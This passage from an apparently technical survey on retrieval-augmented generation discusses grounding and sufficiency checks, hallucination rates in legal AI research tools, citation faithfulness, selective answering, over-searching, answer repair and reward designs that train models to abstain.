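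The first stage removed few responses. It lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, though that moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter is lenient because it disqualifies a response only when all three judge models agree. On 450 human-labelled responses, the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones, so all three could have agreed on at most 19% of them. This assumes that the published miss rates refer to ineligible responses, the only reading that fits so few disqualifications. The scores therefore probably still include credit for some supported but useless answers.

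*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, scores for 15 models ranged from 29.3% for o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores can't be compared with the best score from 2024, 83.6%, because the judges changed. The four highest scores went to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judges. In 2024, judges rated their own outputs about three points too high, but that bias is too small to explain the seven-point gap between fourth place and fifth.

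A live system can get similar protection by separately scoring whether the answer addresses the question, as RAGAS and Amazon's service do.

### Missing conditions and exceptions

A support check looks for claims in the answer that the context lacks, but not for information in the context that the answer leaves out. If a passage tells applicants to bring a passport and a bank statement, the answer "You need a passport" is supported, so it passes the check, but an applicant who relied on it would arrive without the bank statement.

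A good grounding check should flag an answer that drops a condition stated in the supporting passage. For example, "Premium members can cancel at any time" does not entail "You can cancel at any time". But the exception is often in a different passage. One passage might give a fee of £50 while another exempts students. A check that needs only one supporting passage will accept "The fee is £50", which is wrong if the person asking is a student.

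Lexis+ AI made this kind of mistake when it told a user that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, citing *Byrd v. State*. The opinion does describe the law, but the court struck it down, which the answer left out. Magesh and colleagues could not see which parts of a case the tool passed to its model. A checker that read the whole context could have caught the mistake if the ruling was included, but no comparison with the context could have revealed it if the search returned only the description of the law. A sufficiency check would not have helped then either, because a passage that describes the law appears to answer the question completely.

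Detecting omissions requires a list of what a complete answer should contain. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in another part of their benchmark, for about 1,500 questions about images. Human annotators wrote down the essential facts for each question, and a response has to cover them without contradicting anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 67.7%, but it did both in only 46.9%. Measuring only one of the two would have overstated the model's performance.

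A live system has no such list for a new question. A language model can split the question into parts and check that the answer covers each one, much as Mohammadi's pilot study did by hand. This would catch an unanswered part of the question, but not a missing exception that the user didn't know to ask about. Giving the checker the whole document behind each retrieved chunk and asking what qualifications the answer left out might catch more omissions, but it would take more compute.

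### False and outdated sources

A false answer can be fully supported by its source when the source is wrong, as with the falsehoods that Setiawan planted. In law, this happens without anyone planting errors, because old opinions stay in the database after later courts overrule them.

Before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. The Supreme Court had discarded that standard in 2022, when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The tool presented the standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so it appeared in the list of sources with a positive symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis's service for tracking whether cases are still good law. The symbol applies to the case as a whole, so it didn't show that one passage was out of date.

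A safeguard can also hide errors. Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. If so, it kept the outdated rule but removed the citation that could have alerted the reader. The researchers call this dangerous because it makes the claims most likely to be false harder to verify.

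It would be safer to remove outdated material before the generator sees it, or to label each passage with its date and status so that the answer can mention them. Legal publishers already keep such records. Most companies don't for their internal documents, so someone would have to decide which version of a policy is current before software could use that information.

### When the right answer fails the check

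Whether a correct but unsupported answer, such as "1969" in the *Parasite* example, counts as an error depends partly on what users are told to expect from the system.

Some systems promise to answer only from their documents. Casetext advertised that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, would answer from "known, reliable data sources" or not at all. A lawyer who trusts that promise has no reason to suspect that an answer came from anywhere else. On this view, answering from memory is a failure even when the answer is correct and does no harm, because the next such answer might do harm. FACTS Grounding also forbids outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document, so a model that silently corrected a misprint would lose credit.

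Other users mainly want the right answer, and two other parts of the FACTS benchmark measure whether models give it. One asks trivia questions that models must answer from memory, and the other lets them search the web. Both compare the response with a reference answer, regardless of where the model got its information. The table compares the grounding and memory scores for some of the models Cheng and colleagues tested.

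| Model | Keeping to a document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The memory questions are hard by design, since they include only questions that five open models all failed. Even so, answering from memory and keeping to a document are clearly different abilities. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions from memory than Claude Opus 4.5 but was much worse at keeping to a document. A low grounding score does not show that a model writes falsehoods, because adding a true claim that isn't in the document lowers the score as much as adding a false one.

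Magesh and colleagues take a position between these views. They count a correct answer with no citation as incomplete, because it makes no false claim but omits the authority a lawyer needs. If the same answer cites a source that does not support it, they count it as a hallucination. This seems the most sensible rule for "1969" too, because the year misleads the user only if the system presents it as something it found in the documents.

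### How much inference is allowed?

Whether an answer counts as supported also depends on how much reasoning the reader is allowed to do, and even simple arithmetic can cause disagreement. Suppose the context is passage 2 (Bong was born in 1969) and passage 3 (*Parasite* won an award in 2019). "Bong turned 50 in the year that *Parasite* won an award" follows by subtraction. "Bong was 50 when *Parasite* won an award" doesn't follow, because his birthday might have come after the award. The film won at Cannes in May and his birthday is in September, so he was 49. A check that forbids all calculation would reject both sentences, while a careless check that allows it would accept both. FACTS Grounding doesn't help settle this, because it excludes requests that require mathematics or complex reasoning.

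Common knowledge is harder to define. One of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues adopted forbids the use of world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", but it doesn't specify what counts as trivial. They compared it with a similar prompt that lacked both this rule and the instruction to be very strict. On 402 human-labelled responses, GPT-4o accepted 32% of unsupported responses with the stricter prompt, down from 53%, but rejected 17% of supported ones, up from 12%. The prompts differed in a few smaller ways, but the result suggests that a classifier's error rates depend partly on what its developers count as common knowledge.

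*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which three passages are needed to support the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. The passages state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. Without the third passage, most people would reject the claim, but if the city were Paris, many would accept it.

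Their study also measured how requiring explicit support affects accuracy. A language model with 9 billion parameters judged whether claims were true, and a program then applied several rules to each verdict. Under one rule, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stood only if the model had rated at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

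Across three datasets, the system wrongly replied "not enough information" to 34 claims that annotators had labelled true or false. The model had complete evidence for 33 of these. It declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and the rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. In one of those 18, the model's reasoning correctly refuted the claim, but it gave the verdict "supported". The rules caught the inconsistency but did not recover the right answer. These were fact-checking tasks, but similar rules in a RAG system could also reject answers that the context supports.

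The sentence "the documents do not say" is a claim about the whole context, so the right test for it is a sufficiency check. No passage entails it, so a grounding check that requires a supporting passage will reject it even when it is true. The FACTS judge prompt lets the judge model exempt sentences that need no support, such as greetings and disclaimers. If the model classifies this sentence as a disclaimer, it will accept it even when the documents contain the answer.

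The wording of an answer also matters, because excerpts from a case cannot show that the whole case never mentions something. A user of Westlaw's tool got the answer that *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case, *The Hesper*, although the court had expressly relied on it. If the retrieved excerpts lacked that part of the opinion, it would have been true to say "these excerpts do not mention *The Hesper*."

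### Citations to sources the model did not use

A cited passage can support an answer that the model did not get from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" as an example. A model can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

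Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. The word usually means only that the document supports the statement. They call answering first and finding a source afterwards *post-rationalisation*.

To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They first had it answer questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document, with no surrounding facts, and asked the question again with the altered document in the context.

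When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it for that phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the cases where the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites a document because it contains matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. The model could have read the fact in the original document and then chosen citations by matching words, especially since Cohere's prompt has it write the answer once without citations and then again with them. The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from documents altered to attract a false citation, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Wallat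 and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that adding a document might change how the model reaches its answer.

A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited document and check whether the answer changes. They propose this but did not run it. Setiawan's use of misleading passages comes close, but the small models tested had little memorised knowledge to rely on. Post-rationalisation is more likely with famous facts such as Germany's capital.

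How the model arrived at a fact matters little to a reader who opens the citation and finds the fact there. It matters more to a developer who needs to know whether correcting a document will correct the system's answers. According to Wallat and colleagues, a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. Following this advice requires identifying where the answer came from, which a grounding classifier can't do by comparing texts.

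### How reliable are citations in legal research tools?

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge decided.

Their study has a category for such citations. A correct answer is *grounded* if its citations support its main claims, *ungrounded* if it has no citations for them, and *misgrounded* if the cited source does not support them or does not apply. The study counts a response as a hallucination if it is false or misgrounded. A source from the wrong jurisdiction makes an answer misgrounded even if the answer repeats the source exactly, so a perfect grounding classifier would pass some answers that the study counts as hallucinations.

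The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them in advance, and graded the answers by hand. They ran the tests between March and May 2024.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to have helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

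The causes of these errors suggest how much a grounding check could have helped. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of Lexis+ AI's. For example, Westlaw's tool attributed a promise to the court when the opinion attributes it to the defendant. A good checker could catch many mistakes like this by comparing the answer with its source. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and sources that did not apply contributed to 38%. (A single error could have several causes.) A grounding check would miss many of these errors because the answer may match its source.

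Both vendors disputed the results. A LexisNexis executive told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. Yet the company's website promoted the study under the headline *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, claiming that its product did so at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024).

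The company's 90% and the study's 42% could both be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, including some about overturned cases and disagreements between courts, and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But outsiders cannot check the vendors' internal figures. Thomson Reuters also denied the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, and let them test it only after they published their first results.

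Newer tests don't settle the main question. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. Alexi's press release on Business Wire puts Alexi's accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%.

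However, the results do not cover LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released new products, so the 2024 rates describe outdated tools.

Citation errors still occur. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, also called CoCounsel. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the cases in the brief were real, but that the court held this did not excuse the lawyer's failure to check what they contained. One case doesn't show how often this happens. False quotations are easy to detect because a program can search the cited opinion for the exact words, but checking whether the opinion is still good law requires information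 from outside it.

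## When should a system answer, search again or decline?

A system that runs both checks can act on whether the context is judged sufficient and whether the answer is judged supported. Each combination of results suggests a different fault.

| Context | Answer | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Supported | None that these checks can find | Answer |
| Sufficient | Unsupported | The generator misread the passages or added something | Generate again, or repair the answer |
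| Insufficient | Supported | The answer is partial or beside the question | Search for the missing part, or give the partial answer and name the gap |
| Insufficient | Unsupported | The generator guessed or used its memory | Search again, and decline if that fails |

Suppose the generator writes that *Parasite*'s director was born in 1972. If the prompt included passages 1 and 2, another search would waste time because the correct year was already there. If it included passages 1 and 3, the system should search, because generating again would at best produce a refusal or a lucky guess. A grounding classifier alone would flag "1972" in both cases without showing whether to search or generate again.

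Comparing the verdicts can also reveal errors. An insufficient context cannot support a complete answer. If the sufficiency check returns "insufficient" but the grounding classifier accepts an answer that covers the whole question, either one of the checks is wrong or the two allow different amounts of inference.

These checks will often reject good answers. Suppose the sufficiency judge correctly labels 93.5% of sufficient contexts, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on 115 examples, and the grounding classifier wrongly flags 10% of supported answers. If their errors are independent, about 16% of supported answers with sufficient context will fail at least one check. It therefore makes sense to try remedies that do little harm when the verdict is wrong, such as another search, before declining to answer.

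### Answering selectively

The simplest rule, declining whenever the context is insufficient, loses many correct answers. In the 2024 experiments, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore treat the sufficiency verdict as one of two signals that an answer may be wrong.

The other signal is the generator's own confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct. That many calls to a commercial model would cost too much, so they asked those models for their two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and used the higher probability. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, the 24-billion-parameter judge.

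A logistic regression combines the two signals into a risk of error:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient)))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the regression learns *a*, *b* and *c* from graded answers. The system answers only when the risk is below a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but raises accuracy on those it answers. The generator needs no retraining, and developers can choose one threshold for a medical product and another for creative writing.

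Using the sufficiency label along with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. If these are percentage points, a 5-point gain would mean 35 fewer wrong answers among the 700 questions Gemini answers out of every 1,000.

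For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero, so the label added nothing. Joren and colleagues point out that Gemma answered only 18.4% of these questions correctly, so its confidence alone could predict most of the errors. The label may also have been inaccurate. FLAMe read 1,600 tokens at a time and called a context sufficient only if at least one chunk was sufficient by itself, but MuSiQue questions need facts from two to four paragraphs, which often fall in different chunks.

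This method counts a correct answer as a success regardless of its source. Given passages 1 and 3, a model could confidently answer "1969" from memory and pass, so a system that is supposed to give sourced answers still needs the grounding check.

The threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining does neither, the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 90% when *k* is 9. The rule works only if the system's confidence is an accurate probability, and an untrained model's confidence often isn't.

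### Does sufficiency depend on the reader?

Joren and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, as do Chen and colleagues, who built RINSE. But Li and colleagues measure sufficiency by how often a given model answers correctly, so the same passages can be enough for one model and not for another. On their MuSiQue test set, Kimi K2.6 answered correctly 43% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B 25% from the same material.

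Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict this success rate before it answers. They first made several versions of each question's context. For MuSiQue, they used questions that need three supporting paragraphs and showed the model none, one, two or all three. They replaced the missing paragraphs with related but unhelpful ones so that the model couldn't judge a context by its length. The model then answered each version ten times, and they used the share of correct answers as the training target.

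To get a confidence, they ask the model whether its current information is enough to answer correctly. It can reply A (answer now) or S (seek more information). The program reads the scores that the model gives these two letters as its next token, *ℓ*(A) and *ℓ*(S), and computes

*c* = exp(*ℓ*(A)) / (exp(*ℓ*(A)) + exp(*ℓ*(S)))

This takes one pass through the model and generates no text. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

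−*p* log *c* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*)

where *p* is the measured success rate. The loss is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so a model that succeeds three times in ten from some context should learn a confidence of 0.3 for it.

Before training, the largest errors came from nearly complete contexts. In some MuSiQue questions, each step depends on the one before. When given the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last, the untrained model had an average confidence of 0.71, although it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. After training, its confidence on these contexts was 0.16. Its confidence now stayed low until the context included the final fact, rather than rising with each supporting paragraph as it had before training.

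Li and colleagues tested four models on MuSiQue and two sets of medical cases. They report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the success rate, so lower is better. SuffiCE reduced it by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained confidence. Much of the reduction came from correcting the scale. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, SuffiCE lowered the score from 0.197 to 0.078, but a simple rescaling of the untrained confidence lowered it to 0.099.

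Training made a clearer difference to how the model ranked contexts by confidence, which rescaling cannot change. For the same model and dataset, AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.828. Selective answering also improved, but the answers were still not reliable. When a model answered only the 10% of MuSiQue cases in which it was most confident, it was right 68.9% of the time with SuffiCE and 55.2% without it.

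Chen and colleagues object to this kind of training, although their paper doesn't discuss SuffiCE itself. They argue that if the training signal is whether the answer was correct, the model learns what it knows rather than what the passages contain. For example, one MuSiQue question is about the currency used where Billy Giles died. If the passages show that he died in Northern Ireland but not which currency is used there, many models can still answer "the pound" from memory, so SuffiCE would train them to treat this context as sufficient.

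SuffiCE's confidence does take the passages into account. Its training includes the same question with different evidence, and its confidence tracked the resulting changes in success far better than the untrained confidence did. The objection still holds in part, because when the model can answer correctly without the passages, the training target is high whatever they contain. In those cases, high confidence does not show that the passages support the answer.

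Chen and colleagues also argue that such training is tied to one model and cannot be added to a model available only through a paid service. Li and colleagues partly solve this by training a separate 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would succeed. Its Brier scores matched or beat those of Kimi's predictions of its own success on all three datasets. The developer needs only the generator's sampled answers and an answer key, but has to collect new samples when the generator changes.

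The choice between the two definitions depends on what users need. If they must be able to trace an answer to a source, the check should consider only the question and the passages. If they mainly want correct answers, the generator's success rate is more useful, because it also reflects what the model learned in training and whether it can use the passages.

### Searching again

When a context is insufficient, the next search should look for the missing information. In *S2G-RAG*, a small judge model identifies what is missing, such as Chris Columbus's country of birth, and the system adds it to the original question and searches again. Another model selects the useful sentences from the six documents found, and the judge model checks everything collected so far. The loop ends when the judge model finds the collected text sufficient or after four searches.

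On HotpotQA, the full system's answer exactly matched the reference answer for 43.3% of questions. This fell to 39.2% with an untrained judge and 27.5% without a judge, so naming the missing information helped even before training. The system took 1.6 seconds per question, about four times as long as a single search.

The judge wrongly rejects more contexts (31.60%) than it wrongly accepts (6.44%), but the paper is unclear about what these are percentages of. The text calls 6.44% a false-positive rate, which would make it a share of the insufficient contexts, whereas the caption to the same results describes shares of all contexts. The caption's reading implies higher error rates. In a similar run, the documents included every gold page for 52.7% of questions. If the caption is right and that share was about the same here, the judge rejected roughly 60% of the complete sets and accepted 14%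 of the incomplete ones.

Some of these rejections were probably correct. The test counted a context as sufficient if the search had found every gold page, matched only by title, but the judge saw only the sentences that the other model had picked out. If that model had discarded the sentence with the birthplace, the judge was right to call the context insufficient.

It makes sense for the judge to lean towards rejecting contexts, because a wrong rejection usually adds one more search, while a wrong acceptance ends the search too early. However, the system never declines to answer. After the fourth search, it answers from whatever it has collected, even if the judge still finds that information is missing.

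A system that searches whenever information is missing will also search for information that nobody can find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They tested nine models with and without a search tool, which the models could use up to ten times per question.

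| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions handled by abstaining | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% gain in answers and a 12.8% loss in abstention. These are relative figures, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The cost is calculated by adding one unit for each token generated, a quarter for each token read and 500 for each search, then dividing the total by the number of correct answers and proper abstentions. For most models, answering an unanswerable question had the highest cost because they kept searching first.

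When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit step by step to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its abstention kept getting worse and its cost kept rising. OpenAI's deep research version of the model cost about 38,900 units per correct response, 221 times as much as GPT-4o-mini without search.

These results seem to conflict with the *Minecraft* test, where a single search made most models more willing to abstain. However, the questions differ in what a search returns. A list of horse armour that doesn't include copper suggests that the answer is missing, but a search for the capital of Georgia returns confident statements about both Tbilisi and Atlanta. The *Minecraft* models also abstained less once they could search repeatedly, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings.

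Whether a model abstains also depends on what the search returns. The models abstained in 89% to 99% of cases when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but in only 16% to 20% when every relevant document appeared to support an answer. These groups contain different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people rarely write down that something is unknown.

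Xie and colleagues added ten such documents to the collection for every question. Across six models, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the new documents ranked too low in the search results. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention to 60.2% and cut the cost by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised abstention further, to 63.4%, with almost the same loss of accuracy.

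A system could avoid unnecessary searches by first checking whether the question is ambiguous or rests on a false assumption. It can ask whether the user means Georgia the country or the US state, and it can correct the assumption that tigers lay eggs. For other questions, it needs a limit on the number of searches and a rule for stopping earlier. For example, it could stop when two differently worded searches leave the same information missing, then tell the user what it failed to find.

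### Repairing a flagged answer

If the context is sufficient but part of the answer is unsupported, the system can correct that part and keep the rest. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to do this on 916 *RAGTruth* answers that a trained detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and used a 32-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the source supported each one. The estimate was below 0.5 for 3,014 claims.

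One answer included the claim that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the arrest date. The simplest repair is to delete the whole claim. The system can also replace it with the closest source sentence, which here was about the possible prison term, or have a smaller model rewrite it, which produced "She could face 15 years in prison." The system checks each replacement or rewrite before accepting it. If a rewrite fails, the system tries a source sentence, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

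Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Text kept | Still unsupported (Qwen) | Still unsupported (Llama) | Still unsupported (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deleting removed the most unsupported content but also the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because Gemma flagged at least 95% of the answers regardless of the repair method, and even Qwen, which agreed best with *RAGTruth*'s human labels, accepted only 25.6% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean.

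The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged but the annotators considered clean. Only 40% of the claims the verifier rejected overlapped with text the annotators had marked as unsupported. *RAGTruth*'s annotators missed many errors, so some of these edits were probably justified, but Mulakkayala and colleagues could not determine how many.

Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were useful. Deletion always scores well on a measure that counts only unsupported claims, because an empty answer has none. But keeping more text isn't always better. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a supported claim on a different subject, the source's complaint that the menu was too scattered.

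Repairing an answer therefore works poorly when the context is insufficient. With passages 1 and 3, deleting the year from "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in 1972" leaves a supported sentence that doesn't answer the question. After a repair, the system should check that the answer still addresses the question, and search again or decline if it doesn't.

### Training a generator to abstain

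Another approach is to train the generator to abstain, so that it needs fewer corrections. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B and had little success. After training on answers that included some "I don't know" replies, the model almost never abstained. When they used those replies only for questions with insufficient context, it still abstained on only 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

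This is weak evidence against training in general, because it comes from one small model whose saved versions gave very different results. Joren and colleagues chose the version with the most correct answers, which favours a model that guesses over one that abstains.

Reinforcement learning has worked better. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is above zero only when *p* is more than one half, so the model should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the reward for abstaining were also −1, guessing could never do worse than abstaining, and the model should always answer.

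The model was trained only on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives averages across the four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" answers | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
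| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning gave the results expected from the arithmetic. Treating abstention as neutral lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. The model still misjudged how likely it was to be right on unfamiliar material. On MuSiQue, slightly more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, although the reward should have taught it to abstain in such cases.

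Wei and colleagues tried other rewards for abstaining. On CRAG, a reward of 0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and raised abstention from 24.0% to 33.7%. They consider 0 the best value, but they score models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which is the trade-off a reward of 0 trains for. A hospital might reasonably prefer 0.5 because it leads to fewer wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues' objection applies fully to this reward. With passages 1 and 3, the answer "1969" gets a reward of 1, while the accurate response "the documents do not say" gets 0. This trains the model to abstain when it can't produce the correct answer, rather than when the passages don't contain it.

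*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the model for judging whether the passages are sufficient. The model must mark each response as based either on evidence, which it must quote, or on its own knowledge. A response in the right format earns 0.5, and choosing the right category earns 1 more. The quotation and answer earn further credit only when the context is sufficient and the model has marked the response as based on evidence. With passages 1 and 3, a response marked as the model's own knowledge earns 1.5 whether it gives 1969, 1972 or no year. A response marked as based on evidence earns 0.5, even if its answer is "1969".

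Chen and colleagues list GRACE among the methods that learn from answer outcomes, but this part of its reward depends on the evidence. Its remaining weakness is its labels. Zhao and colleagues made insufficient contexts by removing the gold passages from real search results and adding distractors. Kochergin and Konovalov showed that the other passages often still contain the answer, so training will sometimes penalize the model for a correct verdict. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report the best overall accuracy on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,000 annotated examples.

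Besides answering or declining, GRACE allows the model to say that the passages are insufficient and then give its best answer from memory, with a warning that it may be wrong. The user who asks about *Parasite*'s director would learn that he was probably born in 1969 and that the documents don't confirm it. An ordinary grounding classifier would still flag the year, so a system that allows such answers has to exempt claims that carry the warning.
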